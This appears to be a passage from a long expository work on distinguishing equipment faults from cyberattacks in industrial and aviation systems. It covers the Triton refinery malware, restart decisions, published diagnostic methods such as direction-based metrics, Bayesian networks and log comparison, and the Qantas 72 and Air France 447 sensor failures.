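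Even then, some staff thought the shutdown was a mechanical problem. Gutmanis told Rhysider, host of the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, that when the plant asked for his help, it mentioned "mechanical issues" and assured him it was not a big deal. He became alarmed only after he asked more questions and heard about strange logins on a Friday night. At the site he first suspected an employee or a contractor. His team compared the program in the safety controllers with the engineers' own copy and found differences. They knew exactly when the controllers had stopped, so they focused on the computer activity just before then and found the malware on an engineer's workstation. The plant's firewall had recorded both successful and failed connections, which let them trace the activity to somebody outside.

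### A stop that needed no diagnosis

No public account describes a dangerous temperature or pressure on either occasion. The fault was inside the safety controllers. According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, FireEye, the security company that took over the investigation, found that the controllers stopped when the program code in their redundant processors failed a validation check. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the fault to bugs in the malware.

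A failed check of this kind has many possible causes, such as a damaged memory chip or a botched software update. Whatever the cause, the controller might not respond correctly to the next real emergency, and the refinery would be running without protection it depends on. That risk was reason enough for the controllers to stop the refinery without identifying the cause. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, the first shutdown followed within minutes of the malware's installation. Gutmanis's team would have needed days to reach the same decision by diagnosing the fault.

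The stop therefore protected the plant under every explanation then available. If a part had failed, the refinery avoided running with a defective safety controller. If somebody had tampered with the program, it avoided running with a controller that might not respond. If there had been a real process emergency that the screens did not show, the plant would have needed to stop anyway. Stopping meant losing production, which would have been for nothing if the cause was a harmless glitch. But a refinery can usually tolerate a shutdown better than a town can tolerate losing its water supply, and its neighbours do not have to stop with it, whereas disconnections in a power grid can spread.

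### The decision to restart

Restarting the plant, however, was safe under some explanations and dangerous under others. Replacing a defective part would have fixed the problem, but an intruder would still be there after any repair, as one was in June. Gutmanis says that the attackers had two more months in the network and ran their programs several times during them. No public source shows that the safety controllers were out of action in those months, so the plant may still have had its protection, but the managers had no good reason to rely on it.

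In June, Schneider tested the processors and established that they worked, but not why they had stopped. Like the failed reinstallation at Maroochy, the clean result was a reason to look for another cause.

Nuclear regulators had dealt with a related problem decades earlier. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, low water in a steam generator triggered an automatic shutdown signal on 25 February 1983, but neither of the two redundant breakers opened. Operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds later. *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*, published by What is Nuclear, reports that investigators then discovered the same failure had happened on 22 February without the operators knowing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by demanding reviews after every unscheduled shutdown. Its *Generic Letter 83-28* asks plants to make sure they fully understand the cause, and how the safety equipment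 behaved, before they restart. Under its review guidelines, the NRC expects the review team to have determined the root cause and the sequence of events before anyone authorises the restart.

Under such a rule, the refinery could not have restarted in June just because the hardware tested clean. But the rule can cause long delays, because some trips are very hard to explain. A rough calculation shows why a manager might resist it. Suppose 5 percent of unexplained trips come from an intruder, and a security check would always find the intruder but delay the restart by two days. Suppose also that a missed intruder causes another week-long shutdown. On average, the check then saves 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 days of production and loses two, so a manager who considers only production will skip it.

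The possibility of an accident changes the answer. Suppose a missed intruder also has a one-in-ten chance of causing an accident that closes the plant for *D* days. The check is then worth making if 0.05 × (7 + 0.1 × *D*) is greater than 2, that is, if *D* is more than 330. An explosion could easily close a refinery for a year, and the calculation doesn't count any deaths. These figures are invented, but whenever attacks are rare, the result depends heavily on the accident.

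Part of the check also takes very little time. Staff can copy the controller's logs and the workstation's files before anyone cuts the power, and Gutmanis says downloading a controller's logs takes five to ten minutes. If the refinery had preserved the memory in June, the laboratory would have had something to examine besides working hardware. The plant could then have restarted and continued the inquiry, if it had other protection while the inquiry went on.

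According to Jeffries and colleagues, such protection can include relief valves, dikes around hazardous materials and safety circuits built from relays, which can limit an accident even if the programmable controllers fail. With enough of these layers, an owner can accept the risk of running while the safety system is under repair. The paper recommends a written procedure for periods when the safety system is not fully working, which may include having people watch the process and trigger the emergency shutdown by hand. Operators are a weak substitute for a sound controller, given how often HSE expects them to fail, but relying on them is much better than assuming the controller works correctly.

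The pressure to restart returned in August. Gutmanis told Rhysider that when his team arrived, a couple of weeks after the second shutdown, management had already weighed a restart against further investigation and decided that staying down was too expensive. E&E News gives a different order of events, in which engineers were still trying to restart the plant after the malware was discovered. It also quotes a Saudi news outlet that declared the outage "solved" on 14 August, which fits Gutmanis's version better. In either case, the intruders were still active. Soon after the team copied the workstation, someone deleted the malware from it.

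### When the safety system is the target

A serious objection to treating Triton as a success for fail-safe design is that the attackers failed because their software had bugs. If the prosecutors are right, the attackers wanted to keep the safety system from stopping the plant when it should. FireEye concluded, with moderate confidence, that they had caused the shutdown by accident, and Gutmanis said the company "got lucky". Better-made software might have passed the controllers' checks, and the refinery would have kept running with no sign of trouble until it needed the safety system.

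*What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* (*Chemical Processing*, 2018), an analysis by two industry consultants, gives two reasons an attacker might target a safety system: to provoke a shutdown or to prevent one. The consultants think prevention is the more likely aim, since the ordinary control system offers an easier way to provoke a shutdown. A plant has to prepare for both, and stopping by default helps only against attempts to prevent a shutdown, provided the checks that trigger the stop still work.

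The objection is right that one fortunate outcome proves little. Peter Martin of Schneider Electric similarly warned, in Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*, against concluding that there was no problem because the equipment had performed as intended. But this doesn't show that the controllers should have acted differently. If they had ignored the failed check, the plant would have been running with tampered safety controllers, which is what the attackers allegedly wanted.

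The objection does show that the self-check needs its own protection. Redundant processors of the same make share weaknesses, so HSE recommends different technologies, manufacturers or software for systems that must back each other up. The FBI advises keeping safety systems on isolated networks, with a one-way link where other systems need their data. A mechanical relief valve opens at its set pressure regardless of what is in any program.

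People can also weaken a check by growing used to it. The refinery's safety controllers each had a physical key switch meant to prevent changes during normal operation. According to Rhysider, operators received a daily alert that some of the switches were in the wrong position, and they cleared it each time. The alert was correct, but they had seen it so often that they stopped paying attention to it.

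The FBI says that after the August shutdown, the attackers broke into a file server again to collect information on how the facility had responded. Anyone planning another attempt would learn from this information how quickly the owner restarts and what investigators examine, so a restart procedure has to be secure even against an attacker who has read it.

### What an unneeded shutdown costs

Gutmanis said the two outages each lasted about a week. E&E News puts the owner's annual sales at more than $9 billion, or roughly $170 million a week. The loss from each outage was probably well below that, since only part of the complex stopped and idle units don't consume crude oil. Even so, managers would soon look for ways to switch off a controller that tripped every month for no good reason.

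Stopping and restarting are also dangerous in themselves. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns* cites an industry finding that incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. That figure comes from a 1995 handbook that drew on older loss data, and it is unclear whether the figure compares hourly rates or total numbers. The board also cites a 2010 study of refineries in which half of process safety incidents happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. If such events took up 5 percent of a refinery's time, incidents would be 19 times as frequent per hour during them as during steady running.

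During a startup, workers have to stabilize flows, temperatures and pressures together, often while running automatic systems manually. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2005) reported that three of the 38 significant incidents it had investigated since 1998 were catastrophic incidents during startups of continuous process equipment. Those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170.

A plant can also be dangerous after it has stopped. In 2002, a distillation column at First Chemical in Pascagoula, Mississippi, exploded five weeks after it was shut down, injuring three workers. Leaking steam had kept heating the chemicals left inside. Even in a safe state, a plant can need monitoring for as long as it stays shut down, which is a reason not to leave a refinery idle indefinitely while investigators look for a cause.

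These hazards justify efforts to prevent false trips, but not a rushed restart after one. A refinery is most likely to need its safety system during startup, and after an unexplained trip that system is under suspicion. The board advises against bypassing critical safety devices while troubleshooting during a startup or shutdown, but staff will be tempted to bypass them if they believe a faulty device has just lost them a week of production.

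## Two published methods for telling a fault from an attack

At Maroochy and at the Saudi refinery, investigators found the cause by improvising a test after the trouble had started. Researchers have tried to prepare such tests in advance, so that a controller or an operator can use one as soon as a reading looks wrong. One method uses the plant's physical behaviour to give an answer within a fraction of a second. Another combines experts' knowledge of a particular sensor with simple checks, such as cleaning the sensor to see whether the reading improves.

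### Attacks and faults as directions

An actuator affects a plant in a characteristic pattern. For example, opening a valve that lets hot water into a tank raises both the level and the temperature. An intruder who takes over the valve can decide how far to open it, but cannot use it to raise one without the other. A crack in the tank lowers the level but hardly affects the temperature. An engineer who knows both patterns can compare them with what the tank is doing.

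Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, turn this idea into a formula. They describe the plant by the equation

ẋ = Ax + Bu + η

Here x is the list of measured quantities and ẋ is their rate of change. The matrix A describes how the plant behaves when left alone, u is the controller's commands, and B describes how those commands affect the quantities. The last term, η, is the unknown input, which is anything else acting on the plant. If someone has tampered with the commands, η = Bα, where α is the false part of the command. If something has broken, η = Ef, where f is the size of the fault and E is its pattern. Engineers can get E from a failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can break and the effects of each failure.

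Because no instrument measures η directly, a program runs a simulated copy of the plant, feeds it the same commands as the real one, and keeps correcting it to match the measurements. The size and direction of the correction give an estimate of η, which the program smooths to remove noise. The proof that this estimate settles on the right value requires a limit on the size of the unknown input, which the designer has to choose beforehand.

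The example plant has two measured quantities, one actuator and one possible fault, with B = (3, 2) and E = (2, 5). A false command therefore changes the two quantities in the ratio 3 to 2, while the fault changes them in the ratio 2 to 5. If these changes are plotted on a graph, attacks of any size lie on one line through the origin and faults of any size lie on another, about 35 degrees from the first.

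The distinguishability metric compares the estimate with both lines:

M(η) = ‖(I − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ)η‖ − ‖(I − E(EᵀE)⁻¹Eᵀ)η‖

The first term is the shortest distance from η to the attack line, and the second is the shortest distance to the fault line. A positive score means the input is closer to the fault line, so the program reports a fault. It reports an attack if the score is negative and cannot decide if the score is zero.

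For example, an unknown input of (2, 5) is at distance zero from the fault line. The nearest point on the attack line is about (3.69, 2.46), which is 3.05 away, so the score is +3.05. The table shows this input, the matching attack and three invented inputs.

| Unknown input | Distance from attack line | Distance from fault line | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5), exactly the fault's pattern | 3.05 | 0 | +3.05 | Fault |
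| (3, 2), exactly the attack's pattern | 0 | 2.04 | −2.04 | Attack |
| (2.3, 4.6), the fault with some measurement noise | 2.55 | 0.43 | +2.12 | Fault |
| (1, 1), something that raises both quantities equally | 0.28 | 0.56 | −0.28 | Attack |
| (0, 1), something that raises only the second quantity | 0.83 | 0.37 | +0.46 | Fault |

The size of the score depends on the size of the input as well as its direction, so it does not measure confidence. The fault in the first row scores further from zero than the attack in the second only because it is a larger input. When each score is divided by the length of its input, both are 0.57 from zero. A fault one-tenth as large would score about +0.31, although its direction is just as clear. Early or weak disturbances therefore score close to zero, where a little noise can change the sign.

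Roy and Dey tested the method in two simulations, one of a slowly growing fault and one of an attack that pushed the plant to unintended values. The score's sign was correct in both once the estimate had settled. But in the fault case, the score was zero or negative for the first 0.2 seconds, so a controller that acted on it immediately could have treated the fault as an attack.

### What the direction cannot settle

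Sometimes an attack and a fault produce exactly the same unknown input. Their effects on the plant are then identical, and no analysis of its behaviour can separate them, however good the sensors are. The simplest case is a broken actuator. A pump that has seized and a pump that somebody has switched off remotely have the same effect on the water, so E and B are the same and the score is zero. The pump that an operator in Braham found not working was such a case. Pressure readings could have shown that it had stopped, but not why. Someone would have needed to examine the motor or the record of commands, neither of which appears in the equation.

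Overlap is more likely in a plant with many actuators and many possible faults, because together they can push the plant in more directions. A score of zero can also mean that the input is equally far from both lines and matches neither cause.

The method assumes that the sensors report every quantity accurately, that an attack and a fault never happen together, and that there is no third kind of cause. Because of the last assumption, environmental events have no class of their own. If unusually hot weather raised both quantities equally, the fourth row of the table would apply and the program would report an attack. If it raised only the second quantity, the program would report a fault. In both cases neither distance is zero, which is a sign that the input may fit neither class, but subtracting one distance from the other discards that information. A more cautious version could report "neither"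 whenever the input is far from both lines.

The result mostly does not cover the pump controller with the 2 bar reading, because the method assumes accurate sensor readings, and a forged reading and a dead sensor both break that assumption. In either case, the program would take 2 bar as the true pressure and estimate a disturbance that does not exist. A split main fits the model only if the engineers included it among the faults. At Maroochy, the intruder sent false commands to the pumps, which is the kind of attack the model describes, but also interfered with alarms, so the staff could not have trusted what the stations reported. The method is better suited to a plant whose sensors are wired separately from the network that carries the commands.

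### A network of probabilities for a floodgate

*Combining Bayesian Networks and Fishbone Diagrams* (Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues, 2019) starts with the case that the directional method excludes, a sensor that is certainly wrong. The Dutch research group describes a floodgate it visited in the Netherlands. A sensor near the gate sends the water level to a small industrial computer, which alerts an operator to close the gate when the water is too high. A wrong reading can cause a flood if the gate stays open, or delay cargo ships if it is shut unnecessarily.

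The operator can also see a water-level scale from the operations centre. If the scale and the sensor disagree, the operator knows that the sensor's reading is false and can rule out a real change in the water. The scale does the same job as the second gauge in the pump example. The operator still has to find out whether someone has tampered with the sensor or it has failed.

The group does this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. The 2019 paper explains it with a medical example. Smoking makes bronchitis and lung cancer more likely, and each disease can cause fatigue and shortness of breath. When a doctor enters the symptoms, the network is used to calculate how likely each disease is. In the example, a patient who is tired but not short of breath is more likely to have lung cancer than bronchitis.

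The floodgate network in Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures*, has three layers. At the top are contributory factors, which are conditions that existed before anything went wrong. Five make an attack more likely:

- easy physical access to the sensor or its cable
- easy access through the network
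- software inside the sensor
- no updates to that software
- no check that the data are intact

Another three make a technical failure more likely: poor maintenance, a lack of shielding against electromagnetic interference, and a location exposed to bad weather, passing ships or organisms growing on the sensor.

The middle layer is the problem, an incorrect water level, which could come from either an attack or a failure. The bottom layer contains observations and test results. The operator might check whether a second sensor is also wrong, whether the cable has deteriorated, whether there is suspicious traffic on the network, or whether the sensor gives the right level after cleaning.

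### One example from the published probabilities

When all five factors that favour an attack are present and none of the three that favour a failure are, the network calculates a 0.97 probability of an attack. This falls to 0.24 if the sensor is also in an exposed location, to 0.06 if a maintenance problem is added, and to 0.02 if there is a lack of shielding as well.

These figures come from a rule for combining influences that pull in opposite directions:

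P(attack) = [1 − (1 − v₀)(1 − v₁)…(1 − v₅)] × (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃)

Each v from v₁ to v₅ is the probability that one factor alone would make the cause an attack, and v₀ covers unlisted influences. Each d is the probability that a failure factor overrides them. Absent factors drop out of the formula. In the published figures, an exposed location reduces the probability of an attack by about three-quarters, from 0.97 to 0.24. A maintenance problem reduces it by a further three-quarters, to 0.06.

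The test results change this starting figure. The following percentages are invented. Suppose a second sensor would also be wrong in 60 percent of attacks but only 10 percent of failures. If the starting probability is 0.24 and the operator finds the second sensor wrong, the probability of an attack rises to 0.24 × 0.60 / (0.24 × 0.60 + 0.76 × 0.10), or about 0.65. Suppose instead the operator has the first sensor cleaned, which cures 40 percent of failures but coincides with the end of only 2 percent of attacks. If the reading is right after cleaning, the probability of an attack falls from 0.24 to about 0.02.

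The test with the second sensor again depends on sensors failing independently. If both sensors are in the same water, the same growth could foul both, and the network would count an ordinary failure as evidence of an attack. Cleaning is more useful because it is both a test and a possible repair, like the reinstallation at Maroochy.

The figures are also a reason to maintain sensors well. An attack on a neglected sensor is easy to overlook because neglect could also explain the wrong reading. A wrong reading from a clean, sheltered and shielded sensor is more suspicious, so good maintenance helps with diagnosis as well as preventing failures.

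### Where the floodgate probabilities come from

All these probabilities are expert judgements. Chockalingam and colleagues looked for records of real incidents, but Dutch specialists told them there had been few or no cyberattacks on the country's water infrastructure, and the owners considered the existing records too sensitive to share. The group therefore held a workshop with five experts and collected nine usable questionnaires to decide which factors and tests belonged in the network. Another workshop of five experts found nothing to add or change.

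Ten experts then supplied the probabilities, five in a workshop and five through an online questionnaire. They answered individually, using a scale that paired numbers with words, and the researchers averaged their answers with equal weights. The combining rule meant the experts had to supply only nine numbers for that part of the network, instead of considering all 256 combinations of the eight factors. In *Probability elicitation for Bayesian networks*, Chockalingam argues that experts give more reliable probabilities when they have fewer to estimate.

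However, if experts judged that each of the five attack factors alone gave only an even chance of attack, the formula would still give 1 − 0.5⁵, or 0.97, for all five together. Extra factors eventually make little difference, and in two of the published comparisons, removing one of the five leaves the result unchanged to two decimal places. A figure of 0.97 therefore calls for some caution, especially as it comes from specialists who had seen almost no attacks and were told by the researchers to assume a "substantial" threat level. The formula also allows for unlisted causes of attack but not for unlisted causes of failure, even though well-maintained sensors sometimes fail.

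The 2021 network also does not account for human error. The 2019 version included a third answer, "others", for cases such as an operator putting the sensor in the wrong place. The 2021 version probably lacks this answer because the combining rule works only with two alternatives. An operator who uses the 2021 network has to rule out such mistakes separately.

Chockalingam and colleagues demonstrated the network on two invented scenarios, but nobody has tested it on a working floodgate or a test rig built to resemble one. In the first scenario, the sensor was hard to reach but badly maintained, its cable had deteriorated, and cleaning cured the problem, so the network rated a failure more likely. In the second, the sensor was well maintained but easy to reach, and another sensor was also wrong, so the network rated an attack more likely. The results show that the calculation behaves as intended,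 but not how often it would be right. The researchers leave open how much confidence an operator should have in it, and say the probabilities apply only to one type of Dutch floodgate at one level of threat. Another country or industry could reuse the diagram, but would have to ask its own experts for the probabilities.

### Comparing computer logs with physical measurements

A false reading can leave traces in the computers that carry and process it. Ahsan and colleagues look for these traces by comparing three copies of the same power grid measurement, taken from the instrument's own record, the network traffic, and the control program's log. If the value is abnormal but all three copies agree, it was already abnormal when the instrument recorded it, which suggests a fault. If the instrument's copy differs from the other two, something changed the value in transit. If the copies agree but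 the program's later calculations do not follow from them, the problem is in the program.

To find the relevant calculations, the method draws the measurement's path through the program as a graph. In the first case study, this graph had 57 points, and an automatic procedure reduced it to 41. An analyst still has to pick out the parts connected with the incident. The software then looks for patterns in those parts, and the analyst must decide on the cause.

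The paper has five case studies, all using events that the researchers constructed themselves:

1. The cause was a fault. An abnormal magnitude appeared identically in all three copies, and the program processed it as expected. The analyst correctly concluded that there was a fault.
2. The cause was an attack on the data. The instrument had recorded about 1.16 million, while the network and the program both had about 1.43 million. The mismatch identified the attack.
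3. The cause was an attack on the program's memory. All the incoming values were normal, but a later calculation was not, and the analyst found the attack.
4. This was also an attack on the program's memory, but the incoming values were slightly unusual. The three copies looked much like those of a fault, and only the check inside the program led to the right answer.
5. The underlying cause was a fault, but an attacker had also slightly altered the value on the network. The copies no longer agreed, so the analyst blamed false data and missed the fault.

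The fifth answer was half right. Somebody had changed the data, but the analyst stopped looking after finding that one cause. The instrument's own value was the same abnormal figure as in the first case, and comparing it separately with normal values would have pointed to the fault. Roy and Dey assume that faults and attacks don't occur together, but in a real plant they can, so someone who finds signs of an intruder still has to check whether the equipment is sound.

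The five cases leave out other possible errors. A programming mistake or a damaged memory chip could also cause a wrong calculation, as could have happened in the refinery's safety controllers, and the method would attribute it to an attack. A real but unusual event on the grid would produce three matching copies of an abnormal value, just as a fault would. The comparison also begins with the instrument's record, so it cannot show whether that record is true.

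The method needs the program's code, an incident report, recordings from the instrument and the network, detailed program logs and a history of normal values. It can miss a pattern if logs are lost or find a false one if measurements are noisy. Ahsan and colleagues report no accuracy rate because no suitable collection of incidents exists for testing the method. They plan to build one with a company in the industry.

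### Watching the network and the process together

Some of this comparison can happen while the plant is running. *CyPhERS* (Müller, Bao and colleagues, 2023) monitors network traffic and physical measurements at the same time. It learns what normal operation looks like, predicts each value one step ahead and flags the value when the average error over the last ten readings is large. Ten readings took ten seconds in the test data.

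The pattern of flags then suggests a cause. Flags only in the physical measurements point to a physical failure. Flags in the network traffic point to an attack if they include signs such as messages from an unknown device, and to a network fault if they don't. Flags in both suggest that the network problem, whether an attack or a fault, has begun to affect the process.

Müller and colleagues applied this method to recordings from a laboratory rig with eight water tanks, covering 20 attacks and nine physical faults. The program had learned from less than an hour of normal operation. In the first of three scenarios, an intruder interfered with messages between controllers five times. Each time, the network flags appeared before the water levels changed, so an operator could have isolated the devices before any tank overfilled or ran low. A method that waits for the physical process to go wrong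 would have given a later warning.

The program's flags matched the expected patterns for every kind of attack and fault in the recordings. The researchers did not calculate an accuracy rate, because some events were labelled wrongly and others had no label. In one unlabelled event, the flags suggested a network fault affecting all four controllers, which is plausible but impossible to check. The program also kept raising flags for a while after an event had ended, because it was using the abnormal readings to make its next predictions. An operator could mistake these flags for a continuing problem.

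This system would mistake an attack without network activity for a physical failure. If somebody broke a pipe with a tool, the water levels would change but the network traffic would stay normal. The system also needs extra data to identify environmental events. For a solar plant, Müller and colleagues suggest measuring sunlight so that the program can tell a drop in output caused by cloud from one caused by an attacker. Outside temperature serves the same purpose in the pump example.

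### How long the evidence takes

An independent view of the process, such as the floodgate's scale, shows whether the reading is true. Network and computer records help show whether a person is responsible. In the pump example, the independent view provided most of the benefit that night.

An independent view is also usually quicker to get. Reading a scale takes a moment, and the automatic methods take between a fraction of a second and perhaps a minute. Cleaning a remote sensor could easily take an hour or more, including the journey. An analyst probably needs hours to collect logs, choose the relevant paths and interpret the patterns, and far longer if nobody has kept the logs, as at Maroochy.

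The pump example can give a rough idea of how long it is worth waiting. Suppose a perfect diagnosis arrives after some delay, and the losses in the earlier table build up evenly from 3 to 8 a.m. The controller can either keep the pump running until the diagnosis arrives or stop it. The table shows the average cost of each hour's delay, in thousands of dollars.

| Probable causes | Pump running during the delay | Pump stopped during the delay |
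|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night: 8 percent split main, 90 percent dead sensor, 2 percent attack | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| Hard frost: 60 percent split main, 38 percent dead sensor, 2 percent attack | 10.9 | 2.3 |

On an ordinary night, the controller should keep the pump running while it waits. A perfect diagnosis can reduce the loss by at most 4.2 compared with calling the operator, and the delay cancels that benefit after a little under three hours. On a night of hard frost, the controller should stop the pump before investigating. Each hour of investigation then adds about a fifth of the loss it would add with the pump running, so the town has time for a slower and more thorough investigation.

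A slow method can therefore still be useful once the machine is in a state where it can wait with little harm. The refinery was already shut down when its managers had to decide whether to restart, and hours of log analysis would have been a small part of a week-long outage. An aircraft or a moving car has much less time, so it needs a quick check to choose its first response and can run the slower analysis afterward. Some experimental robots divide their reasoning this way.

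Much of the evidence can also be gathered before an anomaly occurs. The floodgate's staff already know whether its sensor is exposed, shielded and well maintained, so they can fill in the top layer of the network in advance. They can also work out beforehand which test would change the answer most per hour spent. Logging, however, has to be running before the anomaly starts.

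## Three Airbus cases: bad data in aircraft that cannot stop

An airliner in cruise cannot shut down as a refinery can. It has to reach a runway, which may be an hour or more away, and until it lands its computers must keep moving the control surfaces using whatever data they have. Airbus therefore designs its aircraft to be fail-operational, with several sensors, several computers and rules for excluding any that disagree with the rest. Two upsets and one crash tested these defences. Nobody has attributed any of the three to an attack, but in the first case investigators never found what triggered the bad data, and Airbus had to fix the problem anyway.

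### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. Its three air data inertial reference units used sensor signals to calculate speed, altitude, attitude and other values for the aircraft's other systems. At 37,000 feet, unit 1 began sending brief wrong values, or spikes, among its correct ones. The autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them false. Two minutes later the nose suddenly dropped.

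The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), found that the flight-control computers had commanded the dive. The command lasted less than two seconds and the aircraft lost only 690 feet, but almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 seated passengers had their seat belts unfastened. The computers commanded a second, weaker dive less than three minutes after the first. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

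The harmful spikes were in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Lowering the nose corrects this. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees, but unit 1 intermittently reported 50.6 degrees. If the angle had really been that high, a dive would have been the right response, so the computers could not simply ignore high readings.

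### How the spikes passed the filter

With three sensors, the simplest protection is to use the middle value, or median. If the readings are 50.6, 2.3 and 2.4, the median is 2.4, and it stays there however high the first reading goes. The A330's computers used the median for most quantities. They also rejected a unit for the rest of the flight if its reading differed too much from the median for too long.

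Angle of attack was an exception because of where the sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When an aircraft slips sideways through the air, the two on the right can both be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one on the left. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2. An average is more vulnerable to one bad reading, so the computers applied two further rules, comparing all three values 25 times a second:

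1. If a value differed from the median by more than a set amount for over one second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. As soon as sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers stopped using the live average and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then took the next live average without checking it.

The second rule covers an error that lasts and one that goes away. If the error lasts, the first rule has removed the bad unit by the end of the 1.2 seconds, and the computers average the two remaining sensors. If it goes away, the live average is correct again. Neither rule covers an error that goes away and returns just as the 1.2 seconds end. The table shows how such an error led to the first dive, according to Airbus's simulations.

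| Seconds after the first spike began | Reading from unit 1 | What the computers did | Angle they used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.6° | Switched to the last good value | 2.3° |
| Before 1.0 | Normal again | Kept unit 1, because the spike had been too short for rejection | 2.3° |
| 1.2 | 50.6° | Accepted the live average of sensors 1 and 2 | 26° |
| 1.2 to about 1.6 | 50.6° | Continued to use the live average | 26° |
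| After about 1.6 | Normal again | Let the value fall at a limited rate | Falling towards 2.3° |

The limit in the last row normally protects the aircraft by stopping a sudden change in the readings from having a sudden effect. Here it delayed the return to the correct value, so a spike of about 0.4 seconds kept the angle above the danger threshold for about 1.8 seconds. During that time, the captain's control stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

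A larger error would have done less harm. If the average had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have switched to a simpler set of control rules without one of the two mechanisms that pushed the nose down. With sensor 2 at 2.3 degrees, the switch would have required a spike of more than 57.7 degrees. The actual spike was below that threshold but still large enough to cause a dive.

Having several computers did not help much. The A330 had three primary flight-control computers, each with two channels that checked each other, and different teams wrote the software for the two channels. But both teams worked from the same specification, so every channel had the same gap in its filter. Because the channels sampled the data at slightly different moments, their readings of the spike differed, which produced fault messages that pointed to the computers instead of unit 1. The crew reset one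 of the computers as instructed, and the second dive came 37 seconds later.

Airbus had introduced the gap in 1991 or 1992, when it redesigned the filter to fix a problem found in flight tests. The new filter handled sudden jumps, steadily drifting values and single spikes. It also blocked almost all the spikes on Flight 72. The ATSB thinks testers would not realistically have tried two spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless they already suspected a problem. It says designers could probably have found the gap by systematically checking how the filter handled every type of input in each mode, especially when it switched between modes.

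The filter was acceptable under the certification standard even with the gap. Flight 72 was the only such case in more than 28 million flight hours. For an effect this severe, the guidance allowed a rate between one in 10 million hours and one in a billion.

### What set off the spikes

The ATSB traced the spikes to the processor module in unit 1, which sometimes labelled the value of one quantity as another. A wrong angle of attack could therefore be a correct value for something else. The investigators could not determine what caused this. Restarting the unit fixed the problem, and later tests found nothing wrong.

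The same failure is known to have happened on only two other flights, both on Qantas A330s. The September 2006 flight had the same unit, and the December 2008 flight had a similar one. More than 8,000 units of this model were in service. If the failure struck units at random, the chance that two of the three cases would involve the same unit would be about 1 in 2,700. This suggests a weakness in that unit's hardware, as the ATSB also concluded, but something still had to trigger the failure.

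All three failures happened within 1,000 kilometres of Learmonth, and a powerful naval radio station near there attracted public suspicion. The investigators considered the station extremely unlikely to be responsible. Designers had built and tested such equipment to withstand about 25,000 times the current that the station would have caused in the unit on Flight 72. The station had also been transmitting almost continuously for over ten years while many other aircraft with the same units flew past. The bureau also considered interference from other sources, software errors, heat and vibration to be unlikely causes.

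That left radiation. High-energy particles from space constantly strike the upper atmosphere and produce showers of other particles, which are mainly neutrons at airliner altitudes. One of these particles can change a bit stored in a computer chip, which engineers call a single event upset. The particles are about 300 times as common at 40,000 feet as on the ground. Radiation levels were normal on all three flights, but on Flight 72 that still meant about 1,000 high-energy neutrons per square centimetre per hour.

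Tests before the accident had shown that neutrons could disrupt this model, but none had reproduced the spikes. Only one test run had used the same type of processor module. An expert told the bureau that the best test would expose the affected units to neutrons with a wide range of energies. The manufacturers did not think this worthwhile, partly because they already knew the model was susceptible and newer units had error correction. The bureau therefore concluded that it had too little evidence to say whether radiation was the trigger.

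### A redesign that did not need the cause

Airbus changed the filter without waiting for an answer. The new version has no 1.2-second memory period. It still averages sensors 1 and 2, but it also monitors each sensor for inconsistent or oscillating values and rejects the unit's air data for the rest of the flight if it finds them. Repeated spikes are now a reason to reject a unit, whereas the old filter kept it in use no matter how many spikes it produced, as long as each lasted less than a second.

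The new rule works the same way whether the spikes come from a weak chip, a neutron or radio interference. It would also reject a tampered unit if the tampering produced the same pattern. Rejecting a healthy unit does little harm, because the aircraft still has two others. A second rejection is riskier, because if the two remaining sensors disagree, their disagreement doesn't reveal which is right.

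Airbus still needed to know that the spikes came from one unit and how they had passed the filter, but not what had triggered them. The unit's maker was in a harder position, because it could not remove a weakness it had not identified. Instead, it improved the self-tests so that a unit with this failure would be more likely to stop transmitting.

### Air France 447 and the three blocked probes

The A330's protections against one bad unit work only if the others are still right. On 1 June 2009 that condition failed on Air France Flight 447, another A330, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, concludes that ice crystals had probably blocked the aircraft's Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed.

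A Pitot probe measures the pressure of the oncoming air. A computer calculates the aircraft's speed from the difference between that pressure and the pressure of the still air outside. If ice fills the tube, the measured pressure falls towards the still-air pressure and the calculated speed drops, even though the aircraft has not slowed down. The probes have heaters and drain holes, but in some high clouds ice crystals enter faster than the heater can melt them. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

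The A330 has three probes, and each supplies a separate computer. This protects well against a broken wire or a failed heater, but a cloud can make all three probes fail at once because they are in the same air and have similar limits. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

A hypothetical example shows how much a common cause matters. Suppose each of three probes fails on one flight in 10,000, independently of the others. Two or more will then fail on about three flights in 100 million. Now suppose that 5 percent of each probe's failures come from a cause that blocks all three. Two or more will then fail on about five flights in a million, more than 160 times as often. A fourth probe of the same type would hardly change that figure.

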